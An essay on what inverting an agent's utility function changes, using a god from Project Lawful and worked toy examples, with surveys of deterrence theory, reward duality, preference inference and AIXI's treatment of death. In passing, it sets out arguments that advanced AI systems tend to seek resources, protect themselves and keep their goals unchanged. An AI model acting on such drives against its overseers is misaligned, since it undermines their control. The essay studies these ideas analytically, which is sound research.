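In the online serial *Project Lawful*, written mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky (as Iarwain) and Lintamande, a god declines to take revenge because he is the utility-flipped version of a god who would have taken it. He is presumably Zon-Kuthon, a god of misery and torture who was once Dou-Bral, a god of beauty, love and the arts. According to TV Tropes' fan-written guide to the serial, Zon-Kuthon has Dou-Bral's utility function inverted, so he hates everything Dou-Bral loved and loves everything Dou-Bral hated. The two gods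 come from the role-playing game Pathfinder. In Paizo's *The Windsong Testaments*, part of the game's backstory, Dou-Bral abandons his sister Shelyn and his followers, travels beyond the edge of reality, and returns as Zon-Kuthon.

Putting a minus sign in front of Dou-Bral's utility function reverses his values, but it doesn't turn his policies into their opposites. The god reasons that if Dou-Bral valued revenge, then Zon-Kuthon should value its absence. But Dou-Bral may have been ready to take revenge only because this deterred his enemies. In that case his vengefulness was a policy, and the god is making what a programmer might call a type error, because he applies to a policy an operation that is defined only for values.

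### Why a threat can pay when carrying it out does not

Suppose Dot can fell part of the forest that Emmy wants to protect. The timber is worth 3 to Dot, and the loss costs Emmy 4. Emmy can then retaliate by wrecking Dot's sawmill, which costs Dot 5 and costs Emmy 1 in time and money. (The numbers in this example and the later ones are original.)

| Outcome | Emmy | Dot |
|---|---|---|
| Dot leaves the forest alone | 0 | 0 |
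| Dot fells trees and Emmy does nothing | −4 | 3 |
| Dot fells trees and Emmy retaliates | −5 | −2 |

Once the trees are down, retaliating makes things worse for Emmy, taking her from −4 to −5. If Dot expects Emmy to reason this way, she fells the trees and gains 3. But if Dot knows that Emmy will retaliate, she expects to lose 2 and leaves the forest alone. Emmy then gets 0 instead of −4 and never has to retaliate. Any probability of retaliation above 0.6 is enough to make felling a loss for Dot on average.

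Emmy's difficulty is making Dot believe the threat. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their freedom to choose. Emmy could, for example, pay someone in advance to wreck the mill if any trees fall, and make the order impossible to cancel. Without such a device, most game theorists would call her threat empty. "Emmy retaliates and Dot stays away" is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails Reinhard Selten's stricter test of subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be best from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

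Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs the device. Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), argued that forming an intention can be rational even when carrying it out would be irrational. David Gauthier replied in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if adopting the policy is rational, so is carrying it out. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). On their theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure matters, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. Dot decided whether to fell the trees by predicting Emmy's procedure, so on this theory Emmy should retaliate, and she doesn't need to bind herself first.

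The obvious objection is that Emmy's trees have already been cut down, and wrecking the mill won't bring them back. Defenders of the policy answer that people who accept this objection are the ones who lose their trees. The strength of that answer depends on d, the share of would-be attackers who take the policy into account and are deterred. If Emmy is known to retaliate, she expects −5(1 − d) from each would-be attacker. If she is known not to, she expects −4. The policy is worth having only if it deters more than 20 per cent of them.

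Emmy's policy also helps only because she is part of the world. Dot can study her, ask her friends about her, or watch what a copy of her does. If nobody could find out how Emmy makes decisions, her policy would deter nobody and would only hurt her.

### The same policy with new enemies

Now suppose someone flips Emmy's utility function, so that she wants the forest gone. Dot's felling, which was worth −4 to Emmy, is now worth 4. Emmy has no reason to deter it, and wrecking the mill would waste time and money that she could spend on felling. So, like the god, she doesn't retaliate.

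In this example, the time and money spent on retaliation still count as a loss after the inversion, because they are useful to Emmy under either goal. If she could instead retaliate only by burning down the mill, and the fire would spread and destroy trees worth 1, the inverted Emmy would count their destruction as a gain. She would value the three outcomes in the table at 0, 4 and 5, and her choice would depend on whether she chooses an act after the felling or a policy before it.

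| | Chooses an act after the felling | Chooses a policy in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Original Emmy | does nothing, so Dot fells, and Emmy gets −4 | retaliates, so Dot stays away, and Emmy gets 0 |
| Inverted Emmy | burns the mill, so Dot stays away, and Emmy gets 0 | does nothing, so Dot fells, and Emmy gets 4 |

The inverted Emmy has the opposite commitment problem. Once Dot has started felling, Emmy would gain by also burning the mill, but Dot won't start if she foresees this. Emmy therefore does best by committing to leave the mill alone. If she is good at following policies, she would have taken revenge before the flip but won't after it.

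So the god's conclusion is correct when the injury was to something that only the old god valued. If his enemies had burned paintings that Dou-Bral loved, Zon-Kuthon would have nothing to avenge. But the inverted Emmy hasn't become forgiving. Her old ally Cal still plants trees, and each planting raises his utility by 3 and lowers hers by 4. She can wreck his nursery, which lowers his utility by 5 and hers by 1. These are the same payoffs as in her old game with Dot, so she has the same reason to be known as someone who retaliates. Similarly, Zon-Kuthon would have as much reason to retaliate as Dou-Bral ever had if the god's enemies had freed Zon-Kuthon's prisoners.

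It can be hard to tell whether a flipped agent is taking revenge. TV Tropes reports that Zon-Kuthon lashed out at his sister and tortured his father. If Dou-Bral wanted his family to be happy, Zon-Kuthon would want to hurt them even if they had never wronged him, though his acts might look like revenge for an old family quarrel.

The worst injury to Dou-Bral may have been the flip itself. It was a catastrophe by Dou-Bral's standards but a benefit by Zon-Kuthon's, just as a flipped Emmy would rather stay flipped. The flip therefore removes its victim's motive for avenging it. Anyone able to flip Emmy can get around her deterrent by flipping her first and felling the trees afterwards. She chose her policy of retaliation because it served her original goal, and once that goal is negated, she has no reason to carry out the policy on behalf of the forest. If she foresees this, she should leave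 the retaliation to somebody else, such as Ben, and make sure that potential attackers know about it.

### Counting revenge twice

Many people do seem to want revenge for its own sake. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger help people make credible commitments. Someone who predictably loses her temper doesn't need a binding contract to make her threats believable. This is one explanation of how a taste for revenge could evolve in creatures that are bad at following policies.

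Suppose Emmy enjoys retaliating, and the enjoyment is worth v to her. After Dot fells the trees, retaliation gives her −5 + v, which is better than −4 if v is above 1. With v = 1.5, she retaliates even if she only ever considers the act in front of her, and Dot, knowing this, stays away. Her taste for revenge thus deters Dot as a policy of retaliating would. But if v were 6, an attack she could avenge would be worth 1 to her, more than peace, so she would try to provoke one.

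If Emmy already follows the best policy, a taste for revenge that exists only to deter attackers counts deterrence twice. With v = 1.5, the policy of retaliating gives her −3.5(1 − d), which is better than −4 even when d is zero. She would therefore wreck the mills of people who had never heard of her and whom no threat could have deterred, losing 1 each time by the values she had without the taste. This is a mistake if someone gives her the taste to make her threats credible, since her decision rule already does that, but not if revenge really is one of the things she values.

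One thread of the serial, *the meeting of their minds*, contains a more general argument against such changes. Its main character, Keltham, is prepared to destroy the world and could make himself feel less pain about doing so. According to the thread, a coherent agent in his place wouldn't make that change, for much the same reason that realistic Emmy declined a flip. Caring less would make the agent readier to destroy the world even in unlikely circumstances where, by its present values, it should stop. It also has nothing to gain by binding itself, because if it would benefit from predictably doing something, it can just do it. Keltham also worries that Pharasma, the goddess whose creation he is threatening, would interpret the change as preparation for extortion.

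For the same reason, a coherent Emmy shouldn't give herself a taste for revenge. It would change her choice only when retaliation would do more harm than good. This argument assumes that other people can tell what her policy is. On Frank's account, they can also learn from anger, because it shows in a person's face and is hard to fake. Anger is therefore useful if Dot can see that Emmy is the angry type but can't see her reasoning, though coherent agents that can read each other's code wouldn't need it.

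How a flip affects Emmy's revenge depends on what kind of agent she was. If she enjoyed retaliating against anyone who injured her, negation turns that gain of 1.5 into a loss of 1.5. The table shows when she retaliates against an injury that lowers her utility by 4, such as Dot's felling before the flip or Cal's planting after it.

| Emmy's attitude to retaliating | If she chooses one act at a time | If she chooses a policy |
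|---|---|---|
| Enjoys it (+1.5) | always | even if it deters nobody |
| Doesn't care | never | if it deters more than 20 per cent |
| Dislikes it (−1.5), after the flip | never | if it deters more than about 38 per cent |

If she chooses one act at a time and depends on anger to make her retaliate, flipping her utility function stops her. The god would then be right to infer that he should decline. If she chooses policies, the flip only makes her a little more selective. If her threat deters everyone, her dislike of carrying it out doesn't matter, because she never has to. Even the small change disappears if she had enjoyed punishing only people who harm forests. After the flip, she would want those people to go unpunished, but she would have no special feelings about punishing planters.

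A coherent god's vengefulness should therefore depend mostly on his decision rule and on how well his enemies can predict him, though his values still determine which injuries matter and how much. Elsewhere in the serial, Keltham sorts superintelligent beings by how much they could gain or lose compared with the default. Some could gain 100 from the best arrangement of the world and lose only 1 from the worst, while others could gain 1 and lose 100. Negating the utility function turns either kind into the other. Suppose maintaining a deterrent lowers an agent's utility by 10, both before and after a flip. An agent that can lose only 1 to its enemies shouldn't maintain it, but after a flip the same agent can lose 100 and should. So a flip could make a mild god much more vengeful without changing his decision rule.

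### Beliefs, skills and resources

The minus sign also doesn't change Emmy's beliefs. She still knows which trees are diseased, what Dot's mill can handle and when the next dry season is due. She keeps her skills too, and she learned a lot about how to start a forest fire during her years of preventing them. If she maximised expected utility before, she still does, provided the minus sign is in her utility function and not in some other part of her.

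She has to reconsider which of her plans serve the negated goal. If we instead negated each of her habits, she would stop saving money, forget to eat and misread maps on purpose, which would make her bad at destroying forests.

Inverting an agent's utility function leaves many of its means unchanged because they are useful for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their utility functions unchanged, and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps against it. None of this depends on the sign of the utility function. Suppose the forest has an even chance of surviving if Emmy does nothing, and a sum of money would let her raise the chance of whichever result she wants to 0.9. If she assigns 1 to a surviving forest and 0 to a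 lost one, the money raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9. It raises the inverted Emmy's from −0.5 to −0.1. Both would take the money, since each gains 0.4.

Although the two want the same means, they are zero-sum opponents when they share a world, so they compete for the money too.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of Omohundro's argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered agents that choose optimally in finite environments with certain symmetries. Roughly, suppose one action leaves open every option that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, and some others too. Then for at least half of the ways of reassigning rewards among the states, the action that leaves more options open is at least as good. The theorems don't imply that any particular agent seeks power, or that an agent and its inverse both do.

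Suppose Emmy comes to a fork where the left path leads to one outcome and the right path leads to a choice among three others. If she is never indifferent between outcomes, she can rank the four in 24 ways. The original Emmy goes left only if the left outcome is her favourite, as it is in 6 rankings. The inverted Emmy goes left only if it was the original's least favourite, as it is in another 6. The two therefore never both go left, and in the remaining 12 rankings both go right.

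With n outcomes on the right and one on the left, an agent and its inverse both go right in (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the possible rankings. This is 80 per cent when n is 9, and zero when n is 1, because the two then always go different ways. The more options an action keeps open, the more likely an agent and its inverse are to both choose it. But the calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, and people and designers don't choose goals at random.

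Some goals are also exceptions to this pattern. If Emmy wants to control as many resources as possible for their own sake, her inverse wants to control as few as possible. With other goals, one of the two agents has much more use for resources than the other. An agent that wants a room at a comfortable temperature needs only a small heater and a thermostat, though it might buy a spare heater in case the first fails. Its inverse can always use a bigger furnace. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions also don't require an agent to want resources. An agent could care only about whether it raises its left hand today, and neither it nor its inverse would need many resources for that. Some inverted agents may even prefer to stop existing, so they would have no reason to protect themselves.

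When both agents want the same resources, taking them harms both. If Dot steals Emmy's savings, the original Emmy has less to spend on protecting the forest and the inverted Emmy has less to spend on felling it. Each has a reason to be known for retaliating against thieves. So if the god's enemies had robbed him of his power or locked him up before his utility function was flipped, the flip wouldn't excuse him from taking revenge.

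## Reward, perception, planner or choice: where the minus sign goes

So far the minus sign has gone into what Emmy wants, while the rest of her has worked as before. But she also has to register her rewards, plan ahead and pick an action, and a sign can flip at any of these stages. Making her pick the option with the lowest score instead of the highest produces the inverted Emmy if she has only one choice to make, but it can produce a different agent if she has two choices in a row.

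### A choice in two steps

Suppose Emmy first goes left or right. If she goes left, she then chooses between rewards of 10 and −10, and if she goes right, between −1 and −2. She values each path at the best reward she could get there, which is 10 on the left and −1 on the right, so she goes left and takes the 10. (The example and the calculations from it are original.)

If someone negates the rewards, the left offers −10 and 10, and the right offers 1 and 2. Her estimates are now 10 and 2, so she still goes left, but then takes the option that used to be worth −10. An observer who saw only her first move could not tell that the rewards had changed.

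Suppose someone keeps the rewards and the estimates but reverses the comparison, so that she picks the lowest number at each step. Her estimates are 10 for the left path and −1 for the right, so she goes right, and there she picks −2. She misses the worst reward because her estimate for the left path assumes that she would pick the highest reward there, when she would actually pick the lowest.

Her first move would make sense if the reversal were about to wear off. If the original Emmy were going to make the second choice, left would lead to 10 and right to −1, so she would go right to get a low reward. Ignorant Emmy made a similar mistake about her future self when someone offered her a flip.

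One might hope that reversing both the rewards and the comparison would restore the original Emmy. It doesn't, and each of the four combinations leads to a different ending:

| Rewards she plans with | Number she picks | First move | Original value of the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | highest | left | 10 |
| Negated | highest | left | −10 |
| Original | lowest | right | −2 |
| Negated | lowest | right | −1 |

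The two reversals don't cancel because neither changes what she assumes about her later choices. If she values each path at the lowest number available there, which is the one she would actually pick, her original estimates become −10 and −2. Picking the lowest estimate then sends her left, where she gets −10, just as negating the rewards did. Reversing both brings her back to 10.

Whether she comes to make such estimates depends on how she learns. Suppose she faces the same choices many times and occasionally tries the other path. In Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, she would update her estimate of a path from the highest number available there, even if she never picks it. Her estimate for the left would stay at 10, and she would keep going right. If she instead updates from the option she picks, her estimate for the left falls towards −10, and she eventually goes left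 and takes the −10.

### Rewards read backwards

The minus sign can also go between the world and Emmy, so that she receives each reward as usual but reads it with the wrong sign. Alexander and Hutter worked out the mathematics of this case in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021). In their model, an agent is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and negative ones count as punishments.

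To get the dual of an agent, one flips the sign of every reward in the history and asks what the original agent would do. (The word has nothing to do with "dualistic" agents, which stand outside their world.) If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history s, and s̄ is the same history with every reward negated, then the dual agent π̄ is

π̄(a|s) = π(a|s̄)

An environment also has a dual, which responds to each history as the original would respond to the flipped history, but gives reward −r where the original would give r. Taking the dual twice gives back the original.

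Their main theorem concerns V(π, μ), the total reward that agent π expects in environment μ:

V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

If both the agent and the environment become their duals, the agent acts as it did before, because the environment reverses the sign of every reward and the agent reverses it back when reading it. Each history is as probable as its mirror image was before the change, and its total reward is the negative of the mirror image's.

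The theorem doesn't imply that the dual agent earns the negative of the original agent's total in the original environment. Suppose Emmy can press a button three times. Button A always pays 0.3 and button B always pays −0.1, but she doesn't know this. She tries A, then B, then repeats whichever paid more, so she earns 0.5. Her dual also starts with A and B but reads their rewards as −0.3 and 0.1, so it repeats B. Its total in actual rewards is 0.1, not −0.5.

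| | A pays 0.3, B pays −0.1 | A pays −0.3, B pays 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emmy | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Dual Emmy | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The two entries on each diagonal are negatives of each other. With the original buttons, dual Emmy earns minus what Emmy would earn with the reversed ones, and Alexander and Hutter prove that this holds in general. Dual Emmy is trying to lose but still comes out slightly ahead, because she presses the better button once while finding out which is worse.

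A dual agent differs from the original only in how it responds to rewards it has already received. If Emmy already knows the reward at each ending of the two-step choice, and no reward arrives until the end, reversing her perception of rewards doesn't change what she does. She still goes left and gets the 10, which she perceives as −10 only after her last choice. If she has to learn by trying each of the four endings once and then repeating the best, her dual goes left and repeats the −10. So reversing the reward signal inverts an agent that learns its goal from the signal, but not one that already has the goal.

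### Scores below zero

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by how much reward it earns on average over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards from 0 to 1, but if punishments are added, a score can be negative.

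Ideally, dual Emmy's score would be exactly minus Emmy's. That holds if every environment has the same weight as its dual, but K depends on the programming language, and in some languages punishments take longer to describe than rewards. Suppose the buttons in the left column of the table take one bit less to describe than those in the right column. An agent that blindly presses A three times earns 0.9 with the left buttons and −0.9 with the right, but the left buttons count twice as much, so the two results don't cancel and the agent gets credit for luck.

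Alexander and Hutter show how to make a language symmetric by requiring every program to begin with one of two keywords. The first runs the rest of the program normally, and the second runs it with all rewards reversed. With a suitable encoding of histories, each environment then has a program exactly as long as its dual's, and Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π) for every agent π. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

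According to the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, and the lowest possible score belongs to "AIXI's twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward as thoroughly as AIXI maximises it. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test. They consider taking the absolute value of the score, which would give that person full marks, and conclude that both measures are valid. The original score measures performance, while the absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently in one direction.

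But the absolute value also misses some agents that learn. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies self-dual agents, which equal their own duals. Some ignore rewards, but others respond only to a reward's size, not its sign. Suppose a version of Emmy tries both buttons and repeats whichever gives the larger reward, ignoring its sign. She presses A, B, A with either set of buttons and earns 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. In a symmetric language her overall score is 0, and so is its absolute value, although she learns from what she sees.

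One can make a self-dual agent out of any agent by tossing a fair coin at the start and acting as either the agent or its dual throughout. In the formal model, an agent has no coin and no private memory, so Alexander and colleagues constructed a rule that behaves the same way by using the agent's own past actions to update the odds of which agent it is playing. They proved that this mixture scores the average of the two. Symmetry therefore follows from assuming only that self-dual agents score 0. Since the mixture is self-dual, ½Υ(π) + ½Υ(π̄) = 0, so every dual agent scores the negative of the original.

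Reversing Emmy's rewards is therefore very different from mixing up her actions. Suppose somebody crosses the wires without her noticing, so that she presses B when she means to press A, and A when she means to press B. She does badly with some sets of buttons, but each such set has a counterpart with the labels exchanged, where the crossed wires do no harm. Alexander and Hutter extend their method to such permutations in an exercise for the reader. If the language treats the labels symmetrically, crossing the wires doesn't change the agent's score.

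Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make use of the agent by reversing its rewards. But in some symmetric languages, no program can work out the sign of every agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail on agents that score 0. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether any symmetric language allows such a program. These programs are given the agent's full description and a fixed convention about which numbers are rewards, while an observer who can only watch Emmy has neither.

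### One behaviour, two opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This is fairly straightforward if the agent always does what is best according to that function, but people make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer their goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The agent's behaviour in every possible situation is p(R).

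They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so it treats any goal as p would treat the opposite goal. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If a planner and a reward function explain everything an agent does, so do the negated planner and the negated reward function. Emmy has spent years protecting a forest. She may love it and plan competently, or hate it and get every plan exactly backwards. If she starts felling trees after a flip, it is just as unclear whether her goal or her planner has changed sign.

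Reversing both the rewards and the comparison changed what Emmy did in the two-step choice because the comparison was only one part of her planner. A greedy planner looks no further than the next reward, so its negated version just picks the lowest number. Negating a planner that looks ahead also requires flipping its assumptions about later choices.

The difference also matters for a popular model of human error, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's estimated value if she chooses well afterwards. Negating the reward function makes Emmy go left more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while changing e^Q to e^(−Q) makes her go right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Only negating the reward function gives the negated planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

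More observation can't distinguish Emmy from her doubly negated version, because the two act alike in every situation and the observer is already assumed to know what they would do. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of a reward function, but the scale doesn't matter, just as it doesn't for utility functions. Two different goals may recommend the same actions in one environment, but the observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in others.

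When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so in any reasonable language the pairs' complexities differ by at most a small constant.

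Even a small constant can matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a ten-bit difference favours the shorter pair by about a thousand to one. Which pair is shorter depends on the language. Often, though, the two pairs are almost the same length. A program that searches for the plan with the largest total is no longer than one that searches for the smallest, and "the forest survives" is about as easy to specify as "the forest is gone".

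Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the realistic one. For example, Emmy may want nothing and have a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever her goals are. A realistic planner would have to include every human bias in detail, such as how much more an irrelevant high number raises what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is weaker, and they state it as a conjecture. The realistic explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. Their result about negation doesn't depend on this conjecture.

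One could rewrite any physical theory with two cancelling minus signs, which would cause no trouble because the predictions would stay the same. Goals are different because people want to use the reward function without the planner. Suppose Ben wants to help Emmy get what she wants, using his own planner, which works well. He plants trees if he decides that she has planner p and reward function R, but cuts them down if he decides that she has −p and −R. Both pairs predict her behavior perfectly, but the minus signs no longer cancel when he combines her reward function with his own planner.

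He can't hedge by averaging the two reward functions either. If he thinks R and −R are equally likely, the expected value of anything he does is ½R − ½R = 0, so he has no reason to prefer planting to felling, or either to staying at home.

### What could settle the sign

Observers have to bring in assumptions from elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions and didn't learn them from observation. The editor of a later introduction to Armstrong's plainer version, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, says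 machine learning couldn't work out a person's biases and goals simultaneously "without more assumptions."

A very weak assumption may be enough to determine the overall sign. Suppose Ben assumes only that Emmy gets more of what she wants than she would by choosing at random. In the two-step choice, random moves earn −0.75 on average, and he sees her earn 10. She does 10.75 better than chance if her goal is R and 10.75 worse if it is −R, so he can rule out −R.

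*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) takes this approach with a stronger assumption, that a person plans close to optimally. It describes methods for learning the person's planner from data, and notes that without this assumption the person could still be minimising the negated reward, since that predicts the behaviour perfectly. One of the methods applies the assumption by pulling the learned planner towards optimal planning.

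Assuming near-optimal planning can also make mistakes look like desires. Suppose Emmy protects her forest well but buys lottery tickets every week and loses money on average. Her choices about the forest score 10 more than random ones would. If she wants money, her choices about money score 1 less than random ones, so her total is 9 above chance. If she wants to lose money, they score 1 more, so her total is 11 above chance. Ben's weak assumption allows both answers, but the assumption of near-optimal planning favours the second, which is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this inference, pointing out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail.

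The assumption that fixes the sign of Emmy's goal as a whole needn't fix the sign of each part. To interpret the lottery correctly, Ben needs a more specific assumption, perhaps that most people want money and overrate small chances of winning it. He would need a similar assumption for every matter on which she might be either perverse or mistaken.

An observer could also look inside the agent's head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have concluded from her cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the two cards. In this situation, the two goals are exact negatives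 of each other, and the two beliefs about who will win are roughly opposite.

Here the second minus sign is in her beliefs, which makes the case easier than a negated planner, because someone could watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest reading the algorithm she uses. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob.

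This only works for an observer who knows what the algorithm's quantities stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" might contain the chance of losing, and brains have no named variables. The same is true of rewards. Alexander and Hutter imagine a parallel universe where researchers write rewards as negative numbers and punishments as positive ones, and those researchers' theory works as well as ours. Someone who looked inside Emmy and saw her pick the lowest number at every step would still have to find out whether low numbers stood for outcomes she was trying to avoid.

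## A reward seeker for whom death counts as zero

Changing the sign of every reward leaves a value of zero unchanged. This hardly matters to an agent that keeps receiving rewards whatever it does. But suppose an agent can die, and its future after death adds nothing to its total. Dying immediately is then worth exactly zero. If all the rewards it could receive while alive are positive, dying immediately is its worst plan, and negating the rewards makes it the best.

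### Beliefs that don't add up to one

This effect is clearest in AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that some program could generate. At each step it receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI gives more weight to the programs that predict its percepts well, and it predicts the next percept by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

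Some of these programs stop, or compute forever without producing another percept, so they predict nothing further. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can separate them from the programs that always go on predicting. This is because of the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. AIXI therefore has to keep both kinds of program among its hypotheses.

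Suppose programs with half the total weight predict a red light, programs with a quarter predict a green light, and the rest have fallen silent. AIXI then gives red a probability of 1/2 and green 1/4. These add up to only 3/4, although no third colour is possible. A probability-like assignment whose total can fall short of one in this way is a semimeasure. (The numbers in this example and the later ones are original, except where a source supplies them.)

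*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing quarter as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Death here means that the agent gets no more percepts and takes no more actions. In the paper's model, an agent is a rule for choosing an action from a history that ends with a percept, so it cannot choose another action without another percept.

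The value of taking action a after history h is then, leaving out the discount on later rewards,

V(h, a) = the sum over percepts e of P(e | h, a) · (reward in e + value of continuing after e)

The missing probability adds nothing to this sum. Martin and colleagues compared this with modelling death as a state that the agent can never leave and where it always receives the same percept. They proved that every plan has the same value in both models if the reward in the death state is 0. So an agent can behave as though death were worth zero even if nobody assigned death a value and nothing in the agent represents it.

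### Why the sign of the rewards decides

Suppose an agent knows its environment, and one of its actions would certainly kill it at once. Every percept has probability zero after that action, so the action is worth 0. Suppose also that at least one other action has a nonzero value.

If no reward is negative, that other action's value can't be negative either. It must be above 0, so the agent doesn't take the fatal action. If every reward is negative, any action that might leave the agent alive has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal one. Martin and colleagues proved both results this way.

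Suppose Emmy is a reward seeker whose rewards run from 0 to 1, so that her inverse's rewards run from −1 to 0. Emmy ranks death at the bottom, level with a life of zeros. Negation reverses her whole ranking, so her inverse ranks death at the top. If the inverse can't die, it looks for whatever gives Emmy the least reward. Its ranking of death is surprising only if we expect it to pursue punishment and forget that dying is an option as well as different ways of living.

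When rewards can be positive or negative, the inverse doesn't always leave. If Emmy can get 10, get −10 or leave, she takes the 10 and her inverse takes the −10, which it counts as 10. If the alternatives to leaving are 10 and 5, only the inverse leaves, and if they are −10 and −5, only Emmy does. The two never both strictly prefer to leave, because Emmy strictly prefers it only when every other plan is worth less than zero to her, and those plans are then worth more than zero to her inverse.

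### Negating rewards and subtracting one

Replacing each reward r with −r or with r − 1 turns rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments between −1 and 0. For an agent that knows its environment and can't leave it, subtracting 1 doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses the same amount. Alexander and Hutter give the example of a slot machine, which a player can leave. The player should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0.

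Suppose Emmy chooses between machine A, which gives a reward of 0.8 each time, and machine B, which gives 0.2. The table shows which machine she chooses when someone changes the rewards, with and without the option to quit.

| Reward after the change | A pays | B pays | If she can't quit | If she can quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |
| r − 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | A | quits |
| −r | −0.8 | −0.2 | B | quits |
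| 1 − r | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | B |

If Emmy can quit, negating the rewards and subtracting 1 from them have the same effect, so someone who only saw her walk away couldn't tell whether her goal had been inverted or her rewards had just been lowered. The last row is the punishment seeker one might have expected, which stays alive and picks the machine Emmy would have avoided. But it isn't Emmy's exact opposite, since neither wants to quit.

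This is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change an agent's choices, because the rule applies only when every outcome, including death, gets the same constant. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the total for a long life more than for a short one, so it penalizes each step of being alive. To leave the agent's choices unchanged, one would also have to assign a reward to each step after death and subtract 1 from it.

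### A dangerous choice

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where death is a risk rather than a certainty. At every step, the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with a reward at step t weighted by 1/2ᵗ.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets

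1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

If it always takes action 2, its chance of still being alive also halves at each step, so it gets

2 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/64 + … = 2/3

The original agent therefore chooses the safe plan. Negating the rewards makes the safe plan worth −1 and the risky one −2/3, so the inverted agent chooses the risky one. Mixing the two actions doesn't help either agent.

If action 2 were harmless, the original agent would take it for the larger reward and the inverted agent would avoid it. Because action 2 is dangerous, the original avoids it and the inverted agent takes it. Someone who saw only the rewards would see the inverted agent collecting 2s and might conclude that it was the one seeking more reward.

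The choices also depend on how likely action 2 is to kill the agent. If that probability were below one third, the original agent would take action 2 and the inverse would choose the safe action.

Subtracting 1 from each reward makes the safe plan worth 0 and the risky one 1/3. The original agent now takes the risk too, although none of its rewards is negative. This doesn't contradict the proof about non-negative rewards, which covered only actions certain to be fatal. When death is merely possible, subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's choice even if none of them becomes negative. Here, subtracting anything more than 1/2 changes it.

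### Learning from not having died

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to learn how dangerous it is. Martin and colleagues showed that if AIXI goes on surviving, its estimate of the danger on the path it is following falls towards zero, whatever the true danger. This happens because, for every risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops producing them. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it has more evidence for the safe environment over the risky one. Only its own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI can't learn from that.

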